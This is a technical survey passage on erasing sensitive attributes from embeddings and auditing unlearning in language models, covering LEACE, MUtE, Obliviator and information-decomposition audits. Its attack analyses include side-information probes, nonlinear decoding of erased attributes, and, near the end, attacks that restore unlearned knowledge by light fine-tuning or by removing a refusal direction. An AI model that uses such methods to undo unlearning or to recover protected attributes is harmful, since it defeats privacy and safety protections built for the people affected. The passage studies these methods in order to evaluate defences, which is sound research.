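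Chowdhury and colleagues describe the upper bound as the minimum leak in relaxed erasure. This is wrong, because the methods in the second and third rows both leak less than the crude method's 0.83 bit. At a leak of 0.5 bit, the sharp form of Fano's inequality allows at most 89% accuracy in predicting S, and the method in the third row reaches that limit. The method in the second row gives a lower average accuracy but reveals S with certainty for half the records.

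### Building the function

The construction is simple when every group has the same set of probabilities, even if their order differs. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues' slides, three groups each have four representations with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in varying order. The function maps the representation with probability 0.1 in each group to one shared output value, the representation with probability 0.2 to another, and so on. R′ then has the same distribution in every group, so it is independent of S. Anyone who knows both R′ and S can recover R exactly, so the function reaches the limit.

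If the distributions differ, the method picks a common output distribution Q and links each group to it by a coupling, a table of joint probabilities whose row sums give the group's distribution and whose column sums give Q. The function looks up the row for R and draws the output at random from it. The output has distribution Q in every group whichever couplings are used, so erasure is always perfect. The coupling with the lowest entropy keeps the most information about R.

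Suppose two groups are equally common. Group A has two representations with probabilities of 50% each, and group B has two with probabilities of 25% and 75%. We use A's distribution as Q, so each of A's representations maps to its own output value. B's rarer representation always maps to the first value, and its more common one maps to the first value a third of the time and to the second otherwise. Both groups then produce each value half the time. About 0.66 bit of information about the original representation survives, against a limit of 0.91.

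Finding the lowest-entropy coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm finds one whose entropy is within 0.53 bits of the minimum. To choose Q, Chowdhury and colleagues try each group's own distribution and a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. They argue that no function can reach the limit when the distributions differ, and they leave the best Q as an open question.

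Their argument assumes that f is deterministic, but the coupling method uses a random function, which can reach the limit if it has more output values. In the example, three values are enough, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. In group A, one representation maps at random to the first or second value, and the other maps to the third. In group B, one maps to the first value, and the other maps at random to the second or third. The output has the same distribution in both groups, and together with S it determines R, so the full 0.91 bit is kept. The same method works for any finite groups with disjoint supports. It lays each group's probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and starts a new output value wherever any group has a boundary.

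If the developer uses a random function to erase the same record twice with fresh randomness, an attacker who sees both values knows that the record belongs to A, because no representation in B can produce both. The developer must therefore store the first output and reuse it.

### Experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, with two groups of 10,000 three-dimensional vectors drawn from a finite set. They compared it with the linear methods INLP and LEACE, with FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to erase the attribute, and with DCA, which optimises the mutual information directly. The linear methods and DCA kept much of R but leaked a lot of information about S. FaRM and KRaM removed S but lost most of the other information. The new method's measured leakage was zero throughout, and it reached the utility limit when the two groups had equal distributions.

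The researchers then erased information about six religious groups from embeddings of online comments. The embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and had 3072 dimensions. They measured utility here by how well a neural network could reconstruct R from R′. The new method leaked less about religion than any of the five baselines and kept about as much of R as FaRM, KRaM and DCA. A classifier trained on the erased embeddings to detect toxic comments was fairer across religions, with minimal loss of accuracy. The results for gender in GloVe word vectors were similar.

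All these tests measure only the information that one type of classifier can use, so the true leak may be larger. On the synthetic data, the construction proves that no information about the attribute remains, but there is no such proof for the embeddings because the researchers had to estimate the distributions.

### New inputs and side information

The proof covers only the distribution the developer used to build f. Suppose the developer in the three-bit example keeps the last two bits, and the population then changes so that in one group the value 00 occurs 40% of the time and the other three values 20% each, while the other group stays uniform. R′ now leaks about 0.02 bit, and an attacker can guess S with 57.5% accuracy.

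Embeddings are harder to handle because they are nearly continuous, so almost every text has its own vector. If each of two groups contributes 10,000 distinct vectors to the sample, every vector has an observed frequency of 1 in 10,000 within its group. Under the paper's construction, any random pairing of the two groups' vectors is then a perfect erasure for the sample, but the resulting function is undefined for the next text. To go beyond the sample, Chowdhury and colleagues smooth the observed vectors into an estimated density. They acknowledge that the distribution may be hard to estimate when data are scarce, which is nearly always the case in 3072 dimensions.

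An attacker with side information can recover an attribute even after an erasure that is perfect for the true distribution. In the three-bit example, let R′ consist of the third bit and a bit indicating whether the first two agree. R′ is independent of S and keeps 2 bits, so by the paper's criteria it is as good as keeping the last two bits. But an attacker who knows the second bit from elsewhere, say the applicant's age bracket, can combine it with R′ and learn S with certainty. If R′ were the last two bits, knowing the second bit would not help the attacker learn S.

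### Continuous representations and overlapping groups

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) extends the theory to continuous representations. It replaces one-to-one pairings with smooth invertible maps that carry each group's distribution to a common one. Because real groups overlap, a representation does not always determine which map f should apply. MUtE therefore trains a predictor of S and applies the map for the predicted group. It builds the maps in rounds. Each round rotates all the vectors, then reshapes every coordinate, separately for each group, to follow a bell curve.

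When the predictor is wrong, the vector goes through the wrong map, and Saillenfest shows that these errors prevent the groups from matching exactly. If the maps are otherwise exact, a vector can deviate from its ideal position only when the predictor errs, so for two equally large groups and an error rate of e, the best attacker's accuracy is at most 50% + e. In the paper's two synthetic tests, a probe could identify the group 94% and 81% of the time before erasure. A predictor as accurate as these probes would give limits of 56% and 69%. After erasure, the probes fell to chance. In practice the maps are estimates too, so even this weaker limit is not a certificate for real embeddings.

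Preserving I(R;R′) does not guarantee that the vectors remain useful. Any one-to-one scrambling of the vectors within a group preserves it, even if ordinary classifiers can no longer use them. MUtE's first round mainly shifts each group to a common centre, which disturbs the geometry less. On a test of word similarity, the GloVe vectors' correlation with human judgements was 0.70 before erasure and 0.71 after MUtE, compared with 0.53 after FaRM and 0.33 after KRaM. But MUtE preserved only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours. Because its maps are invertible, they can also turn the vector of a woman's biography into that of a similar man's. When Saillenfest decoded such vectors back into text, 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the better of two linear methods.

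MUtE's vectors probably still carried information about gender, although Saillenfest reports that probes predicted gender no better than always guessing the larger group. In one test, classifiers predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Their accuracy fell from 80.0% on the original vectors to 70.2% on MUtE's (55.4% with FaRM and 51.2% with KRaM), but the demographic parity gap, which measures how far the predictions differ between men and women, fell only from 0.572 to 0.391. By the data-processing inequality, predictions computed from vectors that carry no information about gender cannot depend on gender, so the gap should be close to zero. The test used about 98,000 biographies, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

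### Cleaning the data before training

A developer can also erase S from the dataset itself. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) replaces each record X with a cleaned record X′. The cleaning function may use S as well as X, so it doesn't need a predictor or disjoint supports. If I(S;X′) ≤ ε, the data-processing inequality gives I(S;T(X′)) ≤ ε for every function T. The same bound therefore holds for every representation or prediction that a current or future model computes from X′.

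The cap applies to a model trained on cleaned data only if the model also receives cleaned inputs and learns nothing about S from any other source, such as the training labels. For example, if a model memorises each person's salary, and salaries differ between men and women, its output for a person in the training data may reveal more about S than X′ does.

Xu and Strohmer prove that, for certain measures of utility, the best perfect erasure moves every group to the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance from the groups. If two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, centred at −1 and 1, erasure shifts each by 1 so that both follow the same curve centred at 0.

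Imperfect erasure protects small groups least. Xu and Strohmer show that the divergence between one group's distribution of X′ and the overall distribution can be as large as the leak divided by the group's share of the population. Membership in a 1% minority has an entropy of only 0.08 bit, so a leak of that size is enough to expose every member.

### Removing only what the forgotten data added

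Xu and Strohmer compare a dataset to a table, where erasing an attribute removes a column and data unlearning removes rows. For data unlearning, they propose removing only the marginal effect, which is the information that the forget set adds to the retained data. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its example, a developer has a licence for a Washington Post article but not for a New York Times article on the same event. Marginal unlearning removes the phrasing and details found only in the Times article and keeps the facts that both articles reported. This may suit copyright cases, but it would not remove a dangerous fact that also occurs in the retained data.

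To measure the marginal effect, let S be a fair coin toss. On heads, the model receives an input from the retained data, and on tails, it receives an input from a mixture of the retained data and the forget set. The marginal effect is the information that the model's output carries about S. Fano's inequality uses this quantity to limit how well anyone can tell the two sources apart from the output. An auditor can check the marginal effect without a retrained reference model.

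The mixing makes this limit weak. If the forget set is 1% of the mixture, the output can carry at most about 0.005 bit about S, even if the model recites every forgotten record and produces those answers nowhere else. A small value is evidence of removal only if it is small relative to this maximum. Xu and Strohmer also define a stricter version that bounds the odds for every possible output, and recitation would violate it, but the version they use for training is an average.

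Forgetting-MarI adds two terms to the training loss: a penalty equal to the marginal effect, and a term that keeps the model's behaviour on the retained data close to the original. Xu and colleagues prove that when the marginal effect is small, the model predicts the tokens of a forgotten passage about equally well whether it is given that passage or some retained one. The gap in average log-probability is at most 2√2·√I/(γa), where I is the marginal effect in nats, a is the forget set's share and γ is the lowest average probability that the model gives to any of the tokens. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if I is about a billionth of a nat or less.

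The experimental results are better than this bound suggests. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on a Harry Potter novel, then removed the sentences about three characters, one character at a time. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell to 13–15% on those sentences and stayed at 60% on the retained text. A common alternative, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained data, made the model forget about the same amount but ruined its general command of English. Separately, a detector that uses output probabilities to infer whether text was in the training data gave nearly the same result for the unlearned model as for a retrained reference model.

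The penalty, however, acts on next-token probabilities averaged over many passages and, in one version, also over all positions in the text. That version compares little more than word frequencies. It would be close to zero for a model that reproduced both the retained and the forgotten half of a novel, because the two halves use nearly the same words equally often. The penalty also applies only to the output, so it does not limit what information the hidden layers retain.

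## Erasure that holds against a class of decoders

Perfect erasure requires the exact distribution of the representation in every group, which nobody knows for real embeddings. A developer can instead aim for a guarantee that covers only a stated class of attackers. The best understood class is linear probes, which predict S from a weighted sum of the coordinates of R plus a constant.

### Equal means

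*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) says that a representation R linearly guards S if no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function, including logistic regression's. It proves that R linearly guards S exactly when R has the same mean in every group, or equivalently when every coordinate of R has zero covariance with S.

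If all groups share a mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss within a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the group's mean, which is the same for every group. Using this one prediction for everyone therefore does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can do better than any constant prediction by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

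The LEACE method makes the means equal with the formula

R′ = R − W⁺PW(R − E[R]).

W rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with S, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all linear maps with an added constant that equalise the means, this one changes R least in mean squared distance. For example, let u and S be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1, and let R = (u, u + S). Only the second coordinate covaries with S. Setting it to zero would erase S but change R by 2 in mean squared distance. LEACE replaces it with u, which also erases S but changes R by only 1.

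Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on embeddings that the language model BERT produced for biographies in Bias in Bios, a dataset labeled by gender and profession. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer predict it better than chance, while accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags, whereas INLP, an older linear method, removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

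The developer has to estimate the means from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds on that sample but not automatically on new data. A logistic probe fitted to the same sample performs at chance by construction, so its failure is no evidence that the guarantee holds on new records.

### The product of two signs

A representation can reveal S completely even when its mean is the same for every value of S. Let R = (a, b), where a and b are independent fair signs, and let S = ab. If S = 1, R is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and if S = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves R unchanged, and logistic regression outputs 50% for every record. But anyone who multiplies the two coordinates recovers S every time. I(S;R) is therefore 1 bit, the whole entropy of S, and Fano's inequality gives no positive lower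 bound on the error of guessing S from R.

"At chance" here refers to probes trained with a convex loss. Some linear rules beat chance when scored by the number of wrong guesses, which is not a convex loss. The rule "guess 1 if a + b > 1, otherwise guess −1" is right for three of the four vectors, or 75% of the time.

Other distributions allow higher accuracy. Suppose R is a single number. In one group it is 1 with probability 90% and −9 otherwise, and in the other group the signs are reversed. Both means are zero, yet the sign of R identifies the group 90% of the time. The abstract of *LEACE* therefore goes too far in claiming that the method provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that a linear score with equal group means can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than not.

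### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a general measure of what a limited attacker can learn. Let V be a family of predictors, each of which turns R into a probability for every value of S. The family must include the option of ignoring R. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss within the family,

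H_V(S|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(S|R)],

and the usable information is

I_V(R→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R),

where H_V(S) is the lowest loss without R. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information. If V is logistic regression, the usable information in the sign example is zero.

In the sign example, adding the product ab to R as a third coordinate raises the usable information from zero to 1 bit, although ab is computed from R alone. Decrypting a message also creates usable information. Xu and colleagues note that an encrypted message and its plain text determine each other, so an observer with unlimited computing power learns the same amount from either. But for a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. It still holds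 for mutual information because, as Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Checklist*, the computation adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly edit a representation so that it resists every nonlinear attacker and stays useful, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation holds S in encrypted form. Every practical probe would then fail to recover S, but a later layer with the key in its weights could still decrypt it.

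Fano's inequality has a counterpart for usable information, but only for some families. A decoder that is wrong with probability P_e can be turned into a predictor that gives its guess probability 1 − P_e and divides the rest equally among the other M − 1 values. This predictor's expected loss is h(P_e) + P_e log(M − 1). If V contains the predictor, H_V(S|R) is at most that loss, which is the sharp form of Fano's inequality with H_V in place of H. Logistic regression does not contain it, because its probabilities change gradually and cannot jump from 25% to 75% at a threshold, so a linear rule can reach 75% accuracy in the sign example even though the usable information is zero. If the family includes predictors with such jumps, the usable information is at least 0.19 bit.

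### Later layers and stronger readers

A neural network can easily make the hidden product readable. For two signs a and b, ab = |a + b| − 1, and a layer can compute the absolute value with two standard units, one for positive inputs and one for negative. So even if a developer erases S linearly at one layer, a linear probe at the next may read it perfectly.

Even a linear classifier at the end of the network can reveal the attribute. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use an arrangement like the sign example, with one cluster of records in each quadrant. A classifier with four output labels, such as four professions, can assign a different label to each quadrant because, although each label's score is linear, choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. Anyone who knows the value of S in each quadrant can then infer S from the predicted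 profession. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any arrangement in which hyperplanes, the flat boundaries of linear classifiers, divide the space into regions that each have a single value of S.

They also prove that, for a binary S and a classifier with two labels, if a family of predictors with only two possible output probabilities can extract less than ε from the representation, it can extract less than ε from the classifier's output too. But this condition is stricter than equal means, and the sign example fails it because the linear rule with 75% accuracy belongs to that family.

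Belrose and colleagues deal with later layers by applying LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the activations produced by the layers already edited. When they removed part-of-speech information from language models this way, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte for LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 3.20 for Pythia 12B. Removing the same number of random directions changed the loss little, so the models evidently relied on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The guarantee at each layer still covers only linear probes, and the paper leaves open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

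### Attackers who know a related label

Even after linear erasure, side information can let a linear probe predict S again. Suppose the attacker knows a binary label K, such as a patient's diagnosis, that is associated with S. He et al. prove that if a linear probe can still predict the diagnosis, linear guardedness cannot hold both overall and within each diagnosis.

Suppose that within each diagnosis the mean of R′ does not depend on S, and call the two means m₁ and m₀. If the share of patients with diagnosis 1 is π₁ in one S group and π₀ in the other, the overall means of the two groups differ by (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀). Because S and diagnosis are associated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so the overall means can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, and then R′ has no linear signal about the diagnosis.

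LEACE equalises the overall means, so if it keeps a linear signal about the diagnosis, it must leave a linear leak within at least one diagnosis. He and colleagues measured such leaks for 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using four vision models. With all four models, an attacker who knew one attribute could still infer the other from the erased embeddings. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the test results with and without the known label differed.

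In chest X-rays, the known label was a collapsed lung and the hidden attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the LEACE-erased embeddings still revealed the tube, even though an attacker with only those embeddings predicted it less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. A version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues therefore equalises the mean embeddings of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. An attacker can still use the diagnosis to predict the tube, and the method still protects only against linear probes.

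### From equal means to equal distributions

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) extends the idea of equal means to nonlinear patterns. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are by implicitly turning each into a list of features, possibly infinitely long, and computing the inner product of the two lists.

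The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures all covariances between the features of R and those of S. It is the sum of the squared singular values of their cross-covariance, just as one could sum the squared singular values of an ordinary covariance matrix. The estimate from n records is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(ACBC),

where A holds the similarities between every two representations, B holds those between their attributes, and C subtracts the averages.

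For two equally common groups, with an attribute similarity of 1 for the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC reduces to (w − c)/4, where w is the average similarity of two representations from the same group and c is the average for two from different groups. In the sign example, w and c are both 0 under the inner product, so HSIC is 0 and misses the leak, as a linear probe does. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖r − r′‖²/4) gives w ≈ 0.568 and c ≈ 0.368, so HSIC is about 0.05 and detects the dependence.

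A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average features. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so if HSIC is exactly zero for the true distribution, R′ has the same distribution in every group. R′ is then independent of S and I(S;R′) is zero, so Fano's inequality applies to every attacker who has no side information.

Earlier kernel methods such as kSAL also map the vectors into a feature space, but they perform only linear erasure there, so a nonlinear probe on the edited features can still find S. Obliviator instead trains an encoder, a small neural network that produces R′, until the kernel can detect no dependence between R′ and S.

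It alternates between two steps:

- The encoder learns to lower the HSIC between its output and S, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original representation, the encoder's current input and, if available, the labels of a useful task such as predicting the profession.
- An eigenvalue problem finds functions of the output that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and, in the sample, have zero covariance with S. The values of these functions become the input for a new encoder in the next round.

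Akbari and colleagues also trained a single encoder without the second step. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

### The cost of erasure

The experiments used Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets. In the tweets, the hidden attribute was race as suggested by dialect, and the tasks were to predict sentiment (Dial-Sentiment) or whether the tweet mentioned another user (Dial-Mention). The experiments compared Obliviator with the linear method INLP and the nonlinear methods AdS, kSAL, FaRM and KRaM, but not with LEACE. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on all three datasets. The table shows how far above chance an attacker still scored after the best older method was applied.

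| Dataset and hidden attribute | Chance | BERT fine-tuned for the task | Original BERT, no task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, gender | 53.7% | 14 points above | 8 points above |
| Dial-Mention, race | 50% | 12 points above | 12 points above |
| Dial-Sentiment, race | 63.1% | 13 points above | 9 points above |

At every level of erasure, Obliviator kept more accuracy on the useful task than the older methods did. On Bias in Bios, erasure made professions noticeably harder to predict from BERT and GPT-2 embeddings, but only slightly harder from the embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when the eraser had the profession labels.

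Removing the last traces of gender information took the most time. With the original BERT embeddings and no task labels, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, lowering it from 63% to chance took 4226 of the 4364 seconds.

Another experiment varied how closely race and sentiment were associated. It used embeddings from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The first column gives the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, which is also the share of sad tweets written in Standard American English.

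| Share | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | When race accuracy is 65% | When race accuracy is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence. But part of the loss is unavoidable if the population itself has this skew. At a share of 80%, with both sentiments equally common, no prediction that is independent of race can be right more than 70% of the time, even if it is made with knowledge of every tweet's true sentiment.

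### Testing the claim against nonlinear attackers

Akbari and colleagues write that Obliviator guards against nonlinear attackers. To test this, they trained seven support vector machines with Gaussian kernels and three neural networks on the erased vectors and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Deeper networks and random forests did no better. This is a stronger test than training a single small network, as some earlier papers did, but it still shows only that these particular attacks failed.

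The researchers' own results show that such failures can be misleading. After erasure with a single four-layer encoder, the neural probes performed at chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. When the researchers passed the erased vectors through Obliviator's second step, the neural probes also reached about 80%. That step had increased the usable information in R′ for these probes, just as decryption does for a ciphertext's reader.

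As with MUtE, the fairness results are another check, because perfect erasure would leave no gap between the groups' predictions. On Dial-Mention, the average gap in how often the groups received each prediction fell from 0.219 to 0.006. On Bias in Bios, it fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147 with BERT and from 0.0205 to 0.0120 with DeepSeek. If 0.0147 is a plain average over the 28 professions, an attacker who sees only the predicted profession can guess the gender correctly at least 57% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Either these figures come from before erasure was complete, or the probes missed information that remained.

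The theory requires HSIC to be exactly zero for the true distribution, but the developer only has a finite-sample estimate that an optimiser has made small. Akbari and colleagues also assume that any dependence between R and S is smooth. Without such a restriction, a sufficiently complicated function would fit a spurious pattern in any finite sample, but a real dependence can violate the assumption. If the two signs in the earlier example take the values 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, HSIC with the same kernel falls from 0.05 to about 0.00001. Multiplying the coordinates still recovers S every time, and I(S;R) is still 1 bit. Normalising the length of each vector, as Akbari and colleagues do, doesn't rule this out, because the vector may also contain many large coordinates. A small HSIC therefore gives no upper limit on the mutual information, so Fano's inequality can't be used to put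 a lower limit on a decoder's error.

To handle large datasets, Obliviator also approximates the computation by replacing the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features with 1500 to 6000 random ones. Even with unlimited data, a value of zero would then show only that these features have equal averages, which is the LEACE condition applied to a longer list of coordinates.

Exact independence may not be possible for such an encoder. It is deterministic, so if no two biographies produce the same vector, each vector identifies its biography, which usually reveals the person's gender. I(S;R′) is then close to H(S), however small HSIC becomes. Perfect erasure avoids this by giving records from different groups the same output.

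### Attackers who learn from samples

A defender of Obliviator can reply that no realistic attacker could exploit such a dependence, because an attacker also has to train a decoder on a finite number of examples and can learn only patterns regular enough to carry over to new records. If a dependence is too irregular for the developer to detect in 100,000 biographies, an attacker with a similar number will probably miss it too.

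The theory of usable information supports this reply up to a point. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N records differs from the true usable information by at most

4·C_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N),

where C_N measures the family's capacity to fit random noise and B limits the size of the predicted log-probabilities. No comparable guarantee exists for estimates of mutual information in high dimensions. But the margin is wide for a binary attribute. With N = 100,000, B = 5 and δ = 0.01, the second term alone is 0.14 bit. Even if the estimate is zero, the family version of Fano's inequality then allows an accuracy of about 71.5%. Reducing this term to the 0.001 bit needed to limit accuracy to about 52% would take nearly two billion labelled records.

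The strength of the reply also depends on what the attacker has. It is most convincing when a hospital releases erased embeddings and keeps the eraser secret, because the attacker can then train only on released records whose attribute they already know. Someone who downloads a model with the eraser built in can run any labelled text through both and produce as many training examples as their budget allows. If they start from a pretrained language model, as generative probes do, they may need far fewer examples.

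An attacker who has the eraser may not need to learn a decoder. Given a list of biographies that might have produced an erased vector, they can compute the erased vector of each, find the match and read the gender in the text.

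## Audits that estimate how much information remains

Most unlearned language models have neither calibrated noise nor a proven eraser. An auditor can still run texts through the model, collect the representations and use them to estimate how much information about S remains. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) do this in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* by comparing a language model before and after unlearning. Here S is a binary label for whether a text belongs to the forget set, R₀ is the text's representation in the original model, and R is its representation in the unlearned model.

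### Removed and residual information

Partial information decomposition divides what R₀ and R together reveal about S into four parts, none of them negative. One part is only in R₀, one is only in R, one is in both, and one appears only when somebody combines the two. The parts satisfy

I(S;R₀) = (only in R₀) + (in both)

I(S;R) = (only in R) + (in both)

and all four add up to I(S;R₀,R). Goel and colleagues call the part found only in R₀ unlearned knowledge and the part found in both residual knowledge. Three equations cannot fix four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. They define the shared part, using a method by Michael Kleinman and colleagues that trains two probes at once.

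One probe, f₀, predicts S from R₀, and the other, f, predicts it from R. Both must give the same probabilities for every text. Under that condition, training minimises the average loss

L = ½ E[−log f₀(S|R₀)] + ½ E[−log f(S|R)],

and the residual knowledge is H(S) − L. In the experiments, both probes are logistic regressions on the last hidden layer.

Suppose half the texts belong to the forget set. If R contains nothing that the second probe can use, its best prediction is 50% for every text. The first probe must then predict 50% too, even if S can be predicted from R₀, so L is 1 bit and the residual knowledge is zero. If both probes can put 90% on the correct label for every text, L is 0.15 bit and the residual knowledge is 0.85 bit.

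In practice, the training penalises disagreement between the probes instead of forbidding it, and a weak penalty inflates the result. With no penalty, an original model that reveals S completely and an unlearned model that reveals nothing about it would give L = 0.5 bit, which implies half a bit of residual knowledge when there is none.

Residual knowledge also leaves out information about S found only in R, which an attacker can also use. Suppose the original model represents forgotten and retained records so similarly that R₀ carries no information about S, and the unlearning method then gives every forgotten record the same blank vector. R now reveals S completely, but the residual knowledge is zero because the shared part cannot exceed I(S;R₀), which is zero. Reporting I(S;R) as well would expose this leak.

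### Results on two benchmarks

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two benchmarks: TOFU, which consists of profiles of 200 fictitious authors, and MUSE, which contains BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and gradient difference also lowers the loss on the retained data. NPO and SimNPO adapt a technique for training models on human preferences, and RMU changes the model's internal activations. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality is TOFU's score for how closely the model's outputs match those of a retrained reference.

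| Method | Forget quality, TOFU | Unlearned knowledge, TOFU | Residual knowledge, TOFU | Residual knowledge, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 bit | 0.41 bit | 0.42 bit |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 bit | 0.32 bit | 0.33 bit |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 bit | 0.26 bit | 0.27 bit |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 bit | 0.14 bit | 0.15 bit |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.09 bit |
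| Retrained reference | 1.00 by definition | not reported | 0.002 bit | not reported |

The methods rank in the same order by residual knowledge on Gemma (9 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion). Ranking them by forget quality can give a different order. On Gemma, NPO scores higher than RMU for forget quality (0.73 versus 0.56) but leaves more residual knowledge (0.23 bit versus 0.07).

These figures give a lower bound on the best attacker's accuracy. The best guess of a binary S from R is wrong with probability at most H(S|R)/2, with H in bits. If S is balanced and 0.41 bit remains, H(S|R) is at most 0.59 bit, so the best attacker is right at least 70% of the time. For RMU's 0.08 bit, the bound is 54%.

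The estimates are not accurate to the two decimal places reported. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(S;R₀), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same for all five methods. For Llama on TOFU, the sum ranges from 0.63 bit for gradient ascent to 0.89 bit for RMU, so at least one of the sums is off by 0.13 bit or more. All 15 residual values on MUSE, for three models and five methods, differ from the corresponding TOFU values by exactly 0.01 bit, which is surprisingly close agreement for such different texts.

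### Memory or topic

A probe may tell the forget set from other texts by topic alone. If the forget set is a Harry Potter novel and the comparison texts are about something else, a probe will succeed on any competent language model, including one that has never seen the novel. The audit therefore needs a reference model retrained without the forget set. Goel and colleagues report one for TOFU, with residual knowledge of 0.002 to 0.003 bit on the three main models. They report none for MUSE or for the smaller models they tested, so part of the residual knowledge in those cases could reflect topic.

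The TOFU figure is reassuring but puzzling. The paper's example of a low-risk text is a question about a retained author, which suggests that the probes separate forgotten authors from retained ones. The original model trained on both groups, so the probes could separate them only by content, such as the authors' names. In a retrained model, the probes could use the same content as well as any differences that come from training on only one group. The retrained model's residual knowledge should therefore be well above zero. A value near zero would make sense if the comparison texts were new to both models.

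### Attacks and abstention

Goel and colleagues also asked whether residual knowledge predicts successful attacks. They used two attacks by Jakub Łucki and colleagues that restore forgotten knowledge. One fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes a direction in the activations associated with refusing to answer. The table shows how closely the attacks' success rates track residual knowledge and Min-K%++, a standard membership inference score.

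| Model | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: Min-K%++ | Direction removal: residual knowledge | Direction removal: Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Residual knowledge is the better predictor in every case. However, if these are ordinary correlations, it accounts for only 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success. A developer could use residual knowledge to decide which models to examine first, but a low value does not show that a particular model will resist attack.

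The probes can also decide when a model should decline to answer. Let p₀ and p be the probabilities that the two probes give to "this text is in the forget set". The risk score is

½(p₀ + p) · (1 − |p₀ − p|),

which is high only if both probes are confident and agree. For a question about one forgotten author's popular book, the values were 0.95 and 0.17, which gives a score of 0.12, and the model answers. For a question about another forgotten author's writing style, they were 0.92 and 0.85. The score is then 0.82, above the threshold of 0.48, and the model abstains. For Llama unlearned with RMU, abstention raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. Abstaining whenever the model was uncertain about the next word raised forget quality only to 0.77. For the other four methods, the risk score raised it by 0.04 to 0.09.

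This filters only the model's answers, so it does not protect against an attacker who reads R. The developer must also run every query through the original model to compute p₀, which means keeping the model that contains the forgotten data. A refusal, like a blank vector, can also reveal what somebody asked to have removed.

### What a probe's error proves

To link the probes to mutual information, Goel and colleagues print Fano's inequality as

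P_e ≥ (H(S) − I(S;R) − log 2) / log 2.

This is the weak form, which excludes nothing when S is binary. It therefore cannot support the conclusion they draw from it, that a probe with a low error rate proves a real leak. The conclusion is nevertheless correct, because the sharp form gives

I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − h(P_e).

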